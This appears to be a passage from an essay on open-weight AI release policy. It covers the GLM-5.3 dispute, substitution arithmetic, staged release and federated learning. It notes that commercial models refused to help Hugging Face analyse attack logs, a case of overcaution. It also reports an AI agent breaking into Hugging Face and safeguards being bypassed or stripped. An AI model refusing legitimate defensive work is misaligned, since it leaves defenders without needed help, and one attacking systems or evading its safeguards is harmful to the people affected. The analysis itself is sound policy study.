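Releasing some models also benefits criminals. The usual measure of this danger is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk, because books and videos already explain it.

Bengio and colleagues point out that marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance and that small increases accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 3 per cent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up 34 per cent higher (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A reviewer should compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest models, so that developers can't excuse their releases by pointing to one another's.

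A developer that withholds a model's weights can release them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of open-weight releases. Websites can take down copies, which stops some casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights still have them and can remove the model's safeguards. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

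This makes a short delay worth more than it would be for a hosted model. Suppose a release would be worth £10 million a year to its users, and three months of extra testing would reveal any flaw that could do £500 million of damage. Waiting costs users £2.5 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above 0.5 per cent. A developer who could switch the model off would lose less from a flaw and could reasonably accept a higher chance of one.

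Published papers are as hard to withdraw as released models, and computer security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish a weakness. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that the answer depends on how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain if they can understand it, have the resources to look for a fix, and can spread that fix. The deciding factor is often whether they can spread a fix, which also depends on whether an effective one exists.

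Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and the public some time later, because the manufacturer can write a patch that millions of computers may install overnight. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths were angry, because the owners would have had to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying computer security practices, since many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, whose weaknesses nobody can fix quickly.

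On this account, a model that finds software flaws is one of the better cases for openness, provided that defenders install the patches. The case for openness looks much weaker in biology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well.

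### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The largest dispute about a release in 2026 concerned software flaws. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to do this in practice environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, and then released them. Baptista and Chen report that it did so because it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have such tools too, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them.

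Anthropic had made the opposite choice that spring with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's 29 September report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The report says that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they grant that defenders can use the model too.

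The similar scores are the more important result for skilled attackers, because better safeguards would mainly have slowed casual misusers, who may be numerous. Running the model isn't much of an obstacle either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H100 chips have twice that memory and would rent for about $16 an hour at the price Hyperstack paid for Kimi K3.

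The main statement in favour of releasing weights is an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations published on 24 July, after the announcement of Kimi K3 but before GLM-5.3. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are just as good. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, says in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that the clearest case for open models is that they keep power over AI from collecting in a few hands.

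Amodei replied to the letter three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted each model tested before release to find out which group it would help more. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he instead supports keeping chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want legal action only against unlawful copying.

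So neither side wanted to ban open models, and in practice they disagreed about who has to prove what before a release. Commercial interests are also involved. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the Trump adviser David Sacks and others have accused safety rules of being a possible shield for the largest companies against competition. Compulsory tests would take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. But a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable at cyberattacks.

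There is little evidence yet about the effects of releasing GLM-5.3. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October, more than a month after the release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the release was harmless, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a host, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

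In July, Hugging Face showed how released weights can help defenders. An AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later identified one of its own research models as the main cause. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records away from other companies. Hugging Face needed weights it could run itself, but they didn't necessarily have to be public. Commey, who describes the case, points out that a tested model kept privately for emergencies could have done the same job.

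### Who would have had it anyway?

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns part of this argument into arithmetic. If a developer withholds a model, people look for a substitute. They may build one, steal one, distil one or wait for another company's release. In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, so

share with a substitute = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. If a release would give each group one unit of useful capability, the amount it adds is one unit multiplied by the share who would still be without a substitute. The rates below are Commey's illustrative ones, applied to a period of one year.

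| | Defenders | Sophisticated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.43 years | 1.05 years |
| Have a substitute after one year | 50% | 61% |
| Capability that release adds | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In this example, withholding the model mostly delays the defenders, because the attackers are better at finding alternatives. That supports the letter's argument, but only narrowly. Release does as much harm as good if a unit of capability does about 1.3 times as much harm in an attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's (0.50 / 0.39 = 1.28), and more harm than good above that ratio. A ratio of 1.3 is plausible, because attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything.

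The example also assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. Commey's starting values are instead 0.95 for defenders and 1.10 for attackers. With these values, the additions become 0.47 and 0.43, and a weight of 1.11 is enough to reverse the comparison.

The sum so far leaves out casual misusers. They can't steal or build a substitute, so a release gives them nearly the full unit. If attackers' and defenders' units count equally, defenders are ahead by only 0.11. Casual misusers would cancel that lead even if each unit of their capability counted for only 0.11 of a defender's. Safeguards in released weights are useful here because they may deter casual misusers, even if they don't stop a criminal group.

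Nobody has measured the rates. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If both groups could use such a model as soon as it came out, and the wait averaged five and a half months, about 89 per cent of each would have a substitute within a year. A release would then add only 0.11 units to either. But a small hospital may need much longer than a criminal group to get a downloaded model working. The substitutes also arrive that quickly only because other developers keep releasing them.

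Commey also compared four policies: hosted or restricted access, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3, restricted access in 18.3 and release with few safeguards in 6.8. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Restricted access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations when he allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 7.7 per cent when he used a narrower range. The exercise is more useful as a list of what to measure, such as how quickly defenders can turn access into protection, than as a recommendation.

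### Between a paper and a full release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a developer should open a model in steps, as far as it can show that each step is safe. They also describe the weakness of leaving this to each company, since one may freely publish what another considers too dangerous. A developer has several forms to choose from:

| | What recipients get | Can the developer withdraw it? | Main weakness |
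|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Small versions or selected users first, full weights later | Only before the weights go out | Others may rebuild the model before the last stage |
| Weights on request | A copy, on conditions | By contract, though a copy may survive | One leak makes it public |
| Hosted fine-tuning | An adapted model on the host's machines | Yes | Recipients must send their data and can't take the model away |
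| Training across sites | A model built jointly, often for members only | Not once members have copies | Every site needs engineers and comparable records |

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, an early language model. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already trained a model of the same size by August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, so the fear looks excessive now, but the delay gave researchers time to study how convincing its text was and how well software could detect it.

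Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender has protection in place before both the public release and the moment when attackers find a substitute:

chance = m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × t))

Here m is how fast defenders deploy protection, s is how fast attackers find substitutes, and t is the length of the delay in years. With Commey's values of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a defender needs nearly five months on average to deploy protection. The chance of being ready in time is 9 per cent with a two-week delay like Z.ai's, and 66 per cent with a delay of 264 days. If defenders took only a week on average (m = 52), a two-week delay would give them an 85 per cent chance. Z.ai's delay may therefore have been long enough for a security company that could patch its own systems in days, but it was probably far too short for a hospital whose equipment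 gets updates twice a year.

**Releasing weights on request** lets a developer choose the recipients and learn who they are. DeepMind does this for AlphaFold 3. Meta tried it with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. A request form is therefore poor protection against people who don't care about contracts, but it is a reasonable way to control commercial use, because a drug company won't want to build a product on leaked weights.

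With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the host trains an adapted copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues place this between ordinary hosted access and open weights. The host can inspect the examples, refuse some of them and close an account. It can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Hosted fine-tuning may be enough for a small firm that wants a model to answer customers in its own style. A hospital that can't upload patient records gets little from it, and any customer can lose the adapted model if the host raises its prices or retires the original.

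Training across sites, or federated learning, is for groups that can't pool their data. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights, and the coordinator averages them:

new weight = Σ (site's examples × site's weight) / all examples

If three similar plants fit the frozen-food plant's energy model to 300, 100 and 100 days of records and get slopes of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.8, the average weighted by days is (600 + 240 + 180) / 500 = 2.04. For a neural network, the sites repeat this sharing and averaging many times. If the bakery joined with 500 days and its slope of 0.8, the average would fall to 1.42, which is too high for the bakery and too low for the plants. Sites should therefore compare how their data differ before they start.

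Federated learning has worked on a large scale in medicine. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati and colleagues (2022) trained a model at 71 sites on scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain tumour. The model was 33 per cent better than one trained only on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would try to remove. No hospital handed over its images, but the weights that sites send back can still reveal something about the patients, so sites may need to encrypt them or add random noise. Somebody must also decide who may use the finished model. A hospital with no engineer can't take part in the training, although it may be among those that would benefit most.

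For the fracture model, the company might begin with five rural hospitals under a signed agreement, run silent trials for three months, fix any problems and then publish the weights. The risk of misuse is low, so the main purpose of the delay is to catch mistakes that are hard to fix once hundreds of hospitals have copies. A company with a model like GLM-5.3 would need to know which defenders are likely to be attacked and how quickly they can patch their systems. It might have to wait until they have patched, even if that means missing its announced release date. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, accept that developers should set stricter limits before releasing weights than before offering hosted access, because developers have so few controls once the weights are released.

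### Checking who used it

How a developer shares its work affects what it can later learn about its use. If it hosts the model, it has logs of every request. If it gives the weights to people who ask, it has a list of their names, but if it publishes the weights, it has only a download count. If it publishes a paper, it can count citations and look for working copies of the method, but companies that use the method privately seldom announce it.

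The developer therefore has to ask hospitals whether they are using the model. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the release of the weights, and the day a particular kind of user had it working. For the fracture model, the last date is the one that matters, and the company could find it by calling the same ten hospitals a year later. If large city hospitals are using the model and the rural ones aren't, publishing more weights won't help the rural hospitals, which may need someone to install it.

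It also helps to write down in advance what would change the decision. Commey suggests a fresh review if another country's developer releases similar weights, if running costs fall sharply, if people strip out the safeguards, or if defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. The review can't undo a release, but the developer can apply the findings before releasing its next model.
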